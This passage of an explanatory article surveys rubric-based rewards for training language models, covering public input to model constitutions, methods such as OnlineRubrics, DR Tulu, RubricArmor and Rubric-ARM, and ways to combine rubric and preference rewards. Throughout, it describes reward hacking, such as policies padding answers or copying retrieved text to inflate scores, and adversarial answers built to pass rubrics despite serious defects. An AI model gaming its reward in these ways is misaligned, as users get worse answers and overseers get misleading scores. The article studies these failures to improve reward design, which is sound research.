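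Writing a rubric also favours values that are easy to state. A rater can prefer one letter of condolence to another without being able to say why, and a preference reward model can learn from that choice, but a rubric's author has to describe the difference in words that a judge can check. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the yes-or-no criteria in *RubricBench* may not capture quality in highly subjective tasks such as creative writing.

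A rubric also gives a few people more power. Someone who writes a general criterion can change the reward for every user by raising its weight, while one rater among a thousand has little influence on a learned reward, even by misreporting their preferences. Expertise justifies some of that power, since most people can't judge whether a drug dose is safe. It is less clear that physicians should decide how blunt or reassuring an answer about a poor prognosis should be.

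Two laboratories have tried asking the public what values their models should follow. In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 American adults to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. The project, Collective Constitutional AI, favoured statements with support in every group of like-minded voters. One way to do this is to multiply the groups' levels of support, so that a statement with 60 percent support in each of two groups scores 0.36, while one with 95 percent in one group and 20 percent in the other scores 0.19. This protects a minority from principles it opposes but also excludes principles that only the minority wants.

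The public's list overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half. The researchers trained one model on each list with the Constitutional AI method. According to their 2024 paper, the model trained on the public's list showed less social bias and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. The public's list has had a smaller known effect on Anthropic's products. When the company released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights.

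In its 2025 collective alignment project, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave, and compared their views with its Model Spec, the public document that describes how it intends them to behave. It reported that participants largely agreed with the document, and it revised some passages where they didn't. In both projects, the company chose the questions and decided which suggestions to adopt. No known study has measured whether either company's changes to its document altered how its released models behave.

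Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec state general aims, while the judge used in training applies specific criteria, weights and instructions. Moonshot published general criteria for Kimi K2, and OpenAI published the propositions from its 2024 safety experiments. But no leading laboratory is known to have released the complete set of rubrics behind a deployed model, so outsiders can dispute a company's stated aims for its models but usually not the criteria it rewards.

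## Revising rubrics and combining them with learned reward models

A rubric's author usually has to finish it before training begins, so it can't cover faults that only appear later. Of the remedies already discussed, Rubric Dropout hides some criteria at each step, and Zhang and colleagues refine the list beforehand by comparing strong answers. Other researchers keep adding criteria while the policy trains, test the rubric beforehand on deliberately bad answers, or use preference comparisons to choose the criteria.

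### Writing new criteria during training

Suppose a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide in a reaction, and the rubric gives nine points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. Two answers mention it. One adds that the limewater reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and the other that the resulting calcium carbonate is slightly soluble in acid. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, consider the first remark useful and the second unnecessary, but the rubric gives both answers full marks.

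Their method, OnlineRubrics, looks for such differences before every update. For each prompt, one training step works as follows:

1. The current policy writes eight answers, and a *control* policy writes eight more. The control is either the untrained model or the policy from the previous step.
2. OpenAI's o3-mini reads the answers in pairs, one from each policy, along with the existing rubric. It turns meaningful differences that the rubric doesn't cover into new criteria with weights.
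3. A second prompt removes duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. GPT-4.1-mini grades the answers on the original and new criteria together.
5. GRPO updates the policy using the resulting rewards.

The published algorithm clears the list of new criteria at the start of each step, and only the original rubric carries over.

Rezaei and colleagues justify the method with a bound on the error in the policy's update. Let g be the gradient under a complete rubric, g′ the gradient under the actual one, and w(k) the weights of the missing criteria. Then

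‖g − g′‖ ≤ √E[‖∇ log π(y|x)‖²] · Σ |w(k)|

The less weight the rubric omits, the closer the update must be to the ideal one. However, the proof assumes that every criterion in the rubric belongs there. The limewater example shows how this can fail. The supposedly useful remark is false, because sulfur dioxide also turns limewater milky. Under its instructions, o3-mini may not add criteria from its own knowledge that neither answer supports, so a confident error in an answer could become a requirement.

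The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 1,500 general prompts with human-written rubrics of about ten criteria each. They compared OnlineRubrics with the fixed rubrics alone and with two other ways of extending them. The first added the same universal criteria to every rubric, as in the checklist experiment. The second had o3-mini derive new criteria from single answers instead of pairs.

| Training reward | Score on held-out human rubrics | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
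|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 55.4 | 30.0 | 28.2 | 50.0 |
| Fixed human rubrics | 61.0 | 46.4 | 28.0 | 52.4 |
| Fixed, plus universal criteria | 59.4 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 53.8 |
| Fixed, plus criteria from single answers | 62.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| OnlineRubrics, untrained control | 62.7 | 54.0 | 31.5 | 55.7 |
| OnlineRubrics, previous-step control | 63.2 | 55.0 | 30.4 | 56.5 |

Both versions of OnlineRubrics beat the fixed rubrics on all four measures, including a test that contains none of the new criteria. In a separate run on science and mathematics prompts, the version with the previous-step control raised accuracy on GPQA-Diamond from 36.2 to 38.1 percent, a difference of about four questions out of 198.

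Training on the fixed rubrics raised the AlpacaEval win rate by 16.4 points, but correcting for length removed the whole gain. With OnlineRubrics, the win rate rose by about 25 points, of which 2 to 3 remained after the correction. Some of the new criteria discouraged padding, such as one that penalizes "over-enumeration", but the universal criteria led to about the same length-controlled win rate (30.3) as OnlineRubrics with the previous-step control (30.4).

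OnlineRubrics can add a missing criterion only if some pair of answers differs on it. If every answer in both groups contains the same false claim, comparing them does not direct o3-mini to that claim. Slow drift is also hard to detect when the control model is only one training step old, although using the untrained model as the control did no better overall. The method does not correct for a lenient judge, and it nearly doubles the number of criteria the judge must check on the general prompts.

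### Keeping the most discriminating criteria

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) let new criteria persist from one step to the next. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and scientific papers and write long answers with citations. Before training, GPT-4.1 read search results for each question and wrote initial criteria, which stayed in the rubric throughout. Using search results let the rubric include facts that a model working from memory might not know.

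At each step, GPT-4.1 reads all the sampled answers and the searches behind them. It writes positive criteria for useful findings that the rubric lacks, and negative ones for bad behaviour, such as copying retrieved text word for word to improve the citation score. After the judge grades the answers, the method deletes any added criterion on which every answer got the same mark. Of the remaining added criteria, it keeps only the few whose marks have the highest standard deviation.

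This pruning prevents saturation and limits the amount of judging, but it can also discard a criterion because the policy has learned to meet it. Once the policy stops copying text, every answer passes the criterion against copying, so the method deletes it. If the copying returns, GPT-4.1 has to identify it again. The ranking also favours common differences between answers over rare ones. With eight answers and yes-or-no marks, a criterion that four answers fail has a standard deviation of 0.50, while one that a single answer fails has 0.33. A style criterion that half the answers fail could therefore displace one that catches a single dangerous mistake.

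Removing the evolving criteria lowered the average score on three benchmarks by up to 2 points, and the gap widened during training. The initial search also helped. In shorter runs with fixed rubrics, the average over four benchmarks rose from 54.7 to 56.7 with criteria based on search results and to 55.6 with criteria written from memory. Most of the gain from search-based criteria came from one test with questions about scientific literature, where the score rose from 73.4 to 82.8. On another research benchmark, the score fell from 68.6 to 66.9.

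The complete training run raised the four-benchmark average from 53.9 to 65.6. Shao and colleagues also used Qwen3-8B, the model the policy started from, both to write the criteria and to judge the answers. After 1,000 steps, the policy trained this way averaged 58.3, compared with 59.6 for the one trained with the GPT models, so the gains don't depend on a much stronger judge. But all four benchmarks use rubrics for grading, and none of the comparisons includes a preference reward model.

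### Auditing a moving target

A rubric that changes during training is harder to audit. In the OnlineRubrics experiment, three passes over the 1,500 general prompts, with about eight new criteria per prompt each time, produce roughly 36,000 criteria, compared with the 15,500 or so that annotators wrote. Each new criterion affects the policy in the same training step in which it is created, before anyone could plausibly have read it.

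The training reward also becomes harder to interpret. Scores of 0.7 at step 100 and step 1,000 come from different lists of criteria, so the policy may be improving or declining even when the reward curve is flat. Shao and colleagues found that a higher training reward did not necessarily come with better benchmark results. Testing a single edit is also harder, because changing one criterion changes the policy's answers, which changes the criteria that the model writes next. Two runs whose rubrics first differ by one clause soon have rubrics that differ throughout.

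Developers can recover some of what they lose by storing every criterion with its training step, weight and the answers that prompted it. They also need a test that the new criteria can't alter. Rezaei and colleagues used held-out human rubrics for this, scoring the policy on them ten times in each pass over the data.

### Attacking the rubric before training

Repairing a rubric before training begins avoids these problems, because people can still read the final version first. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, do this by trying to cheat the rubric and then fixing the weakness they find. Their system, RubricArmor, starts with a rubric that a language model writes from the prompt alone.

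In each round, an attacker model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but contains a serious defect, and names the defect. A verifier grades the answer. If it gets full marks, a quality judge checks whether the defect is real and substantially lowers the answer's quality. The attack succeeds only if the judge confirms both.

A repair model then rewrites the rubric to catch the defect. The verifier must fail the bad answer on at least one criterion of the new version. A reviewer must also confirm that the rewrite keeps the other valid criteria and that each criterion is atomic, self-contained and distinct from the rest. The attacker and the repair model have access to a record of earlier rounds. The process ends after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted change.

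Yang and colleagues used nine sets of answer pairs to measure how often the better answer scored higher under the resulting rubrics. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote the rubrics and GPT-4.1-mini graded the answers.

| How the rubric was made | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| From the prompt alone | 70.1 |
| Attacker describes a defect but writes no answer | 71.7 |
| Attacker writes an answer without deliberate defects | 72.8 |
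| Refinement by comparing strong answers | 74.0 |
| Full attack and repair | 77.1 |

The two partial versions show that the method needs a concrete bad answer. Without one, the repair model works from suspected defects and may penalize valid answers. The rubrics also stayed short. On the JudgeBench benchmark, they grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on average, so the gain came mostly from better criteria.

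Attack and repair helps more when the first draft of the rubric is weaker. On JudgeBench, it raised accuracy from 62.1 to 73.6 percent when Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote the rubrics, but only from 85.4 to 86.3 percent when the stronger GLM-5.1 wrote them.

The researchers then trained three small Qwen policies with GRPO on 2,000 prompts. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons with other methods of writing rubrics. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the length-controlled AlpacaEval score was 28.9 before training, 30.2 with rubrics written from the prompt alone, 31.9 with rubrics refined using strong answers and 33.6 with RubricArmor. Without length control, the policy trained on rubrics refined using strong answers scored slightly higher than the one trained with RubricArmor. Some of RubricArmor's leads were tiny, such as 0.3 points over the next best method on the same measure for Qwen3-4B.

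Yang and colleagues describe the length-controlled results as indirect evidence of less reward hacking. The evidence is indirect because a final benchmark score doesn't show whether the proxy reward and quality diverged during training. A direct test would track a stronger judge's score throughout training, with both the original and the repaired rubrics.

RubricArmor can find only the rubric omissions that a language model can identify. In the main experiments, the same Gemini model acted as attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer, so a medical error that it treats as fact would go undetected in all four roles. RubricArmor also counts a bad answer as an attack only if it gets full marks, so it would ignore an answer that collects easy points but misses the diagnosis. A policy in training can increase its reward with such answers, and it rarely gets full marks on a long rubric.

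### Criteria learned from preferences

Preference labels are another way to find out what a rubric should contain. *OpenRubrics* has a dataset of about 36,000 prompts, each with answers ranked by preference. A language model uses the prompt, answers and labels to write a rubric that explains the preference. In one example, the task is to make the sentence "I was delighted to hear from you" negative. The preferred answer is "I was not delighted to hear from you", and the rejected one is "I did not hear from you". The rubric's hard rule is to put the sentence into the negative, and its principles are to keep the sentence's meaning and structure.

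The same language model then judges every pair of answers using the rubric. If at least half of its verdicts match the labels, the rubric passes, and the dataset keeps only the pairs with matching verdicts. Four answers to a prompt form six pairs, so a rubric with three matching verdicts passes, and those three pairs are kept.

This removes rubrics that contradict the preferences, but not rubrics that match them for the wrong reason. If the longer answer was preferred because it was accurate, a rubric that requires detail will reproduce the label just as well as one that requires accuracy. A useless rubric can also pass when the model would have picked the preferred answer without it.

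The last stage uses the labels to train the reward itself. One Qwen3-8B model learns to write a rubric from the prompt alone. Another learns to predict which of two answers is labelled as better, given the prompt and the rubric. On reward benchmarks, the pair averaged 70.1 percent accuracy, compared with 57.7 percent for the same base model without this training and 61.7 percent for the best competing judge of similar size.

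Some of the labels came from preference reward models. For the science and medical prompts, *OpenRubrics* generated several answers and used two scalar reward models, one from the Skywork series, to pick the best and the worst. The rubrics for those prompts therefore describe, at least in part, what those two models score highly. The paper acknowledges that its rubrics may reflect biases in the underlying models and datasets.

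*Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Rubric-ARM, which starts from a rubric writer and a judge trained in this way and improves both with reinforcement learning. Training alternates between two phases. In the first, the rubric writer stays fixed while the judge earns reward for verdicts that match the labels and for addressing each criterion. In the second, the judge stays fixed while the writer earns reward when its rubric leads the judge to the labelled answer. Average accuracy rose from 70.1 to 74.8 percent, while reversing the order of the phases gave only 72.4 percent. The researchers explain that a judge that still makes many mistakes gives the rubric writer a noisy training signal.

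Both papers used their reward to label pairs for DPO and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same policy as in the checklist experiment.

| Source of the preference labels | IFEval | InFoBench | Arena-Hard, style-controlled | AlpacaEval, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 42.8 | 36.2 |
| Checklist | 78.6 | 84.1 | 48.4 | 37.1 |
| Skywork reward model | 76.4 | 82.0 | 50.3 | 41.5 |
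| *OpenRubrics* | 79.5 | 83.0 | 53.1 | 41.3 |
| Xu and colleagues | 80.4 | 83.7 | 59.5 | 42.5 |

In the original experiment, the checklist did better on explicit instructions, and Skywork did better on general conversation. The rubrics learned from preferences did well on both, which suggests that the two signals carry partly different information. The comparison is only approximate, because both papers took most of the earlier scores from the checklist paper instead of repeating the training. When *OpenRubrics* retested the released checklist policy, the policy scored 81.5 on InFoBench instead of 84.1.

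Xu and colleagues also trained the policy online with GRPO, using the judge to compare each sampled answer with the policy's single most likely one. The policy's average score across instruction-following tests and AlpacaEval rose from 46.8 to 55.4 with this judge, compared with 52.3 for RM-R1, a judge that reasons before choosing. They did not run the same test with a Bradley-Terry model.

Much of the gain may come from the trained judge rather than the criteria. For the comparison with RubricArmor, Yang and colleagues used only the rubric-writing models from *OpenRubrics* and Rubric-ARM, and had GPT-4.1-mini score each answer on their criteria. Accuracy was 68.0 percent for *OpenRubrics* and 68.5 percent for Rubric-ARM, below the 70.1 percent for rubrics that Gemini wrote from the prompt alone. The test somewhat disadvantages both systems, because their rubric-writing models are small and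 they were built to compare answers in pairs. Even so, the results are consistent with the trained judges having learned preferences that the rubrics don't state.

CDRRM, by Liu and colleagues, provides similar evidence. When they randomly deleted one to three criteria from each rubric in existing training data and retrained the reward model, accuracy fell from 95.7 percent to 95.2 percent at worst. They conclude that most rubrics contain redundant criteria, but the model could equally have learned to predict the labels without using the rubric much.

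Their own method produces shorter rubrics. A language model first analyses each answer separately and must support every judgment with a passage from the text. It then condenses the differences between the two analyses into a few criteria, and a filter again keeps only the rubrics that reproduce the label. With 3,000 training examples, an 8-billion-parameter rubric writer and an untrained judge averaged 85.8 percent on three reward benchmarks, against 79.9 for a Skywork model of the same size. Training the judge as well raised the average to 87.0.

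The advantage over scalar models comes mostly from pairs in which style misleads. On RewardBench, Skywork scored 92.5 percent and the fully trained CDRRM 92.0. On the hardest part of RM-Bench, where the worse answer is presented more impressively, Skywork scored 46.6 percent, below chance, and CDRRM scored 81.0. Better training data can apparently fix much of scalar models' weakness here without a rubric, since the newer Skywork model that Weng and colleagues tested scored 92.8 percent on RM-Bench as a whole, ahead of CDRRM's 85.8.

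CDRRM's rubric generator also takes both answers as input. Different pairs of answers to the same question can therefore get different rubrics, and nobody can inspect a rubric before the answers exist.

In all these systems, a bad rubric can mislead the judge. *C2* (2026) addresses this by measuring how each rubric changes the verdict. Suppose that without a rubric, a model gives the preferred answer a 60 percent chance of being better. A rubric that raises this to 80 percent counts as helpful, and one that lowers it to 40 percent counts as misleading. Contrasting examples of helpful and misleading rubrics train the rubric writer to produce helpful ones and the judge to recognize them. If the judge classifies a rubric as misleading, it ignores the criteria and picks the better answer without them. This limits the harm from wrong criteria, but the reward in those cases is again an unexplained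 preference.

With these systems, the difference between a rubric reward and a preference reward model becomes a matter of how much is learned from preference comparisons. A Bradley-Terry model learns all its weights from them. Rubric-ARM learns both the criteria and the judge from comparisons, but its reward still depends on a rubric that people can read. The method of Gaebler and colleagues takes its rubric items from a written constitution and uses comparisons only to set their weights. A clinician's rubric with fixed weights does not use comparisons directly, although the judge that applies it may have learned from them. The more a rubric depends on comparison labels, the more it can inherit their biases, including a preference for length or agreement. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* found that rewarding a rubric writer for correct verdicts made its rubrics less faithful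 to the task, so a readable rubric does not necessarily give the real reasons for a verdict.

### Sums and gates

A developer can also keep the two rewards separate and combine their scores. In its safety experiments, OpenAI added a rule-based score to a learned preference reward.

The main difficulty with adding the two rewards is that their scales differ. A rubric reward often lies between 0 and 1, while Bradley-Terry scores have no fixed range. Suppose that, within a group of answers, the preference scores have a standard deviation of 2, the rubric scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, and the two are independent. The preference reward then accounts for 99 percent of the variance of the sum, and the rubric has little effect on GRPO's updates. Standardizing each score within the group before adding them gives both the same influence, but it also magnifies trivial differences when the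 answers have nearly equal rubric scores or nearly equal preference scores.

Adding the rubric and preference scores also lets a high preference score offset a dangerous error, just as an answer's other strengths can within a weighted rubric. A *gate* prevents this by ranking every answer that fails an essential criterion below every answer that passes, and using the preference score only to rank answers within each group.

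Gates make the judge's errors more harmful. If the judge wrongly rejects 5 percent of correct answers on each of five essential criteria, independently, 23 percent of fully correct answers fail the gate. Gates therefore suit a few requirements that a program or a reliable judge can check. Among the answers that pass, the policy can still raise its reward through whatever the preference model overvalues, such as length.

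Another option is to combine the signals inside one network. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) trains a model with two outputs that share an internal representation. One output learns from comparisons, and the other learns to predict ratings on separate attributes. According to the paper, the attribute ratings make the overall score harder to exploit on unfamiliar answers, while the more plentiful comparisons improve the attribute scores. The attributes have names, but how the model scores them is no easier to interpret than how an ordinary preference model scores an answer.

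No known study compares the same policy trained on a preference reward, a rubric reward, their sum, and a gated combination of the two, so the choice among these designs still depends on arguments like the ones above.

### What developers say they use

Technical reports from Chinese developers describe several of these combinations. In its 2025 report on the reasoning model R1, DeepSeek says it used preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. Its report on DeepSeek-V3.2, published later that year, describes a different reward for general tasks, in which a language model judges answers using a rubric specific to each prompt.

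Zhipu's report on GLM-4.5, also from 2025, describes combining two reward signals for general tasks, one from a reward model trained on human preferences and the other from a language model that scores answers with rubrics. Zhipu says each source makes up for limitations of the other. For Kimi K2, Moonshot used a judge that compared answers using written criteria, and it kept updating the judge during training with results from tasks that a program can check.

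These reports show that at least some companies now use rubrics in training large models. It's unclear from them how much the rubrics contributed, because none compares the finished model with one trained on a single signal.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google disclose less. The documents they publish with new models focus on test results and safety evaluations, and usually describe post-training in general terms, such as reinforcement learning from human and AI feedback. OpenAI's research papers describe rule-based rewards and methods for turning reward models into rubrics, but don't identify the rewards used to train its current models. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of a closed model's behaviour comes from written criteria and how much from learned preferences.
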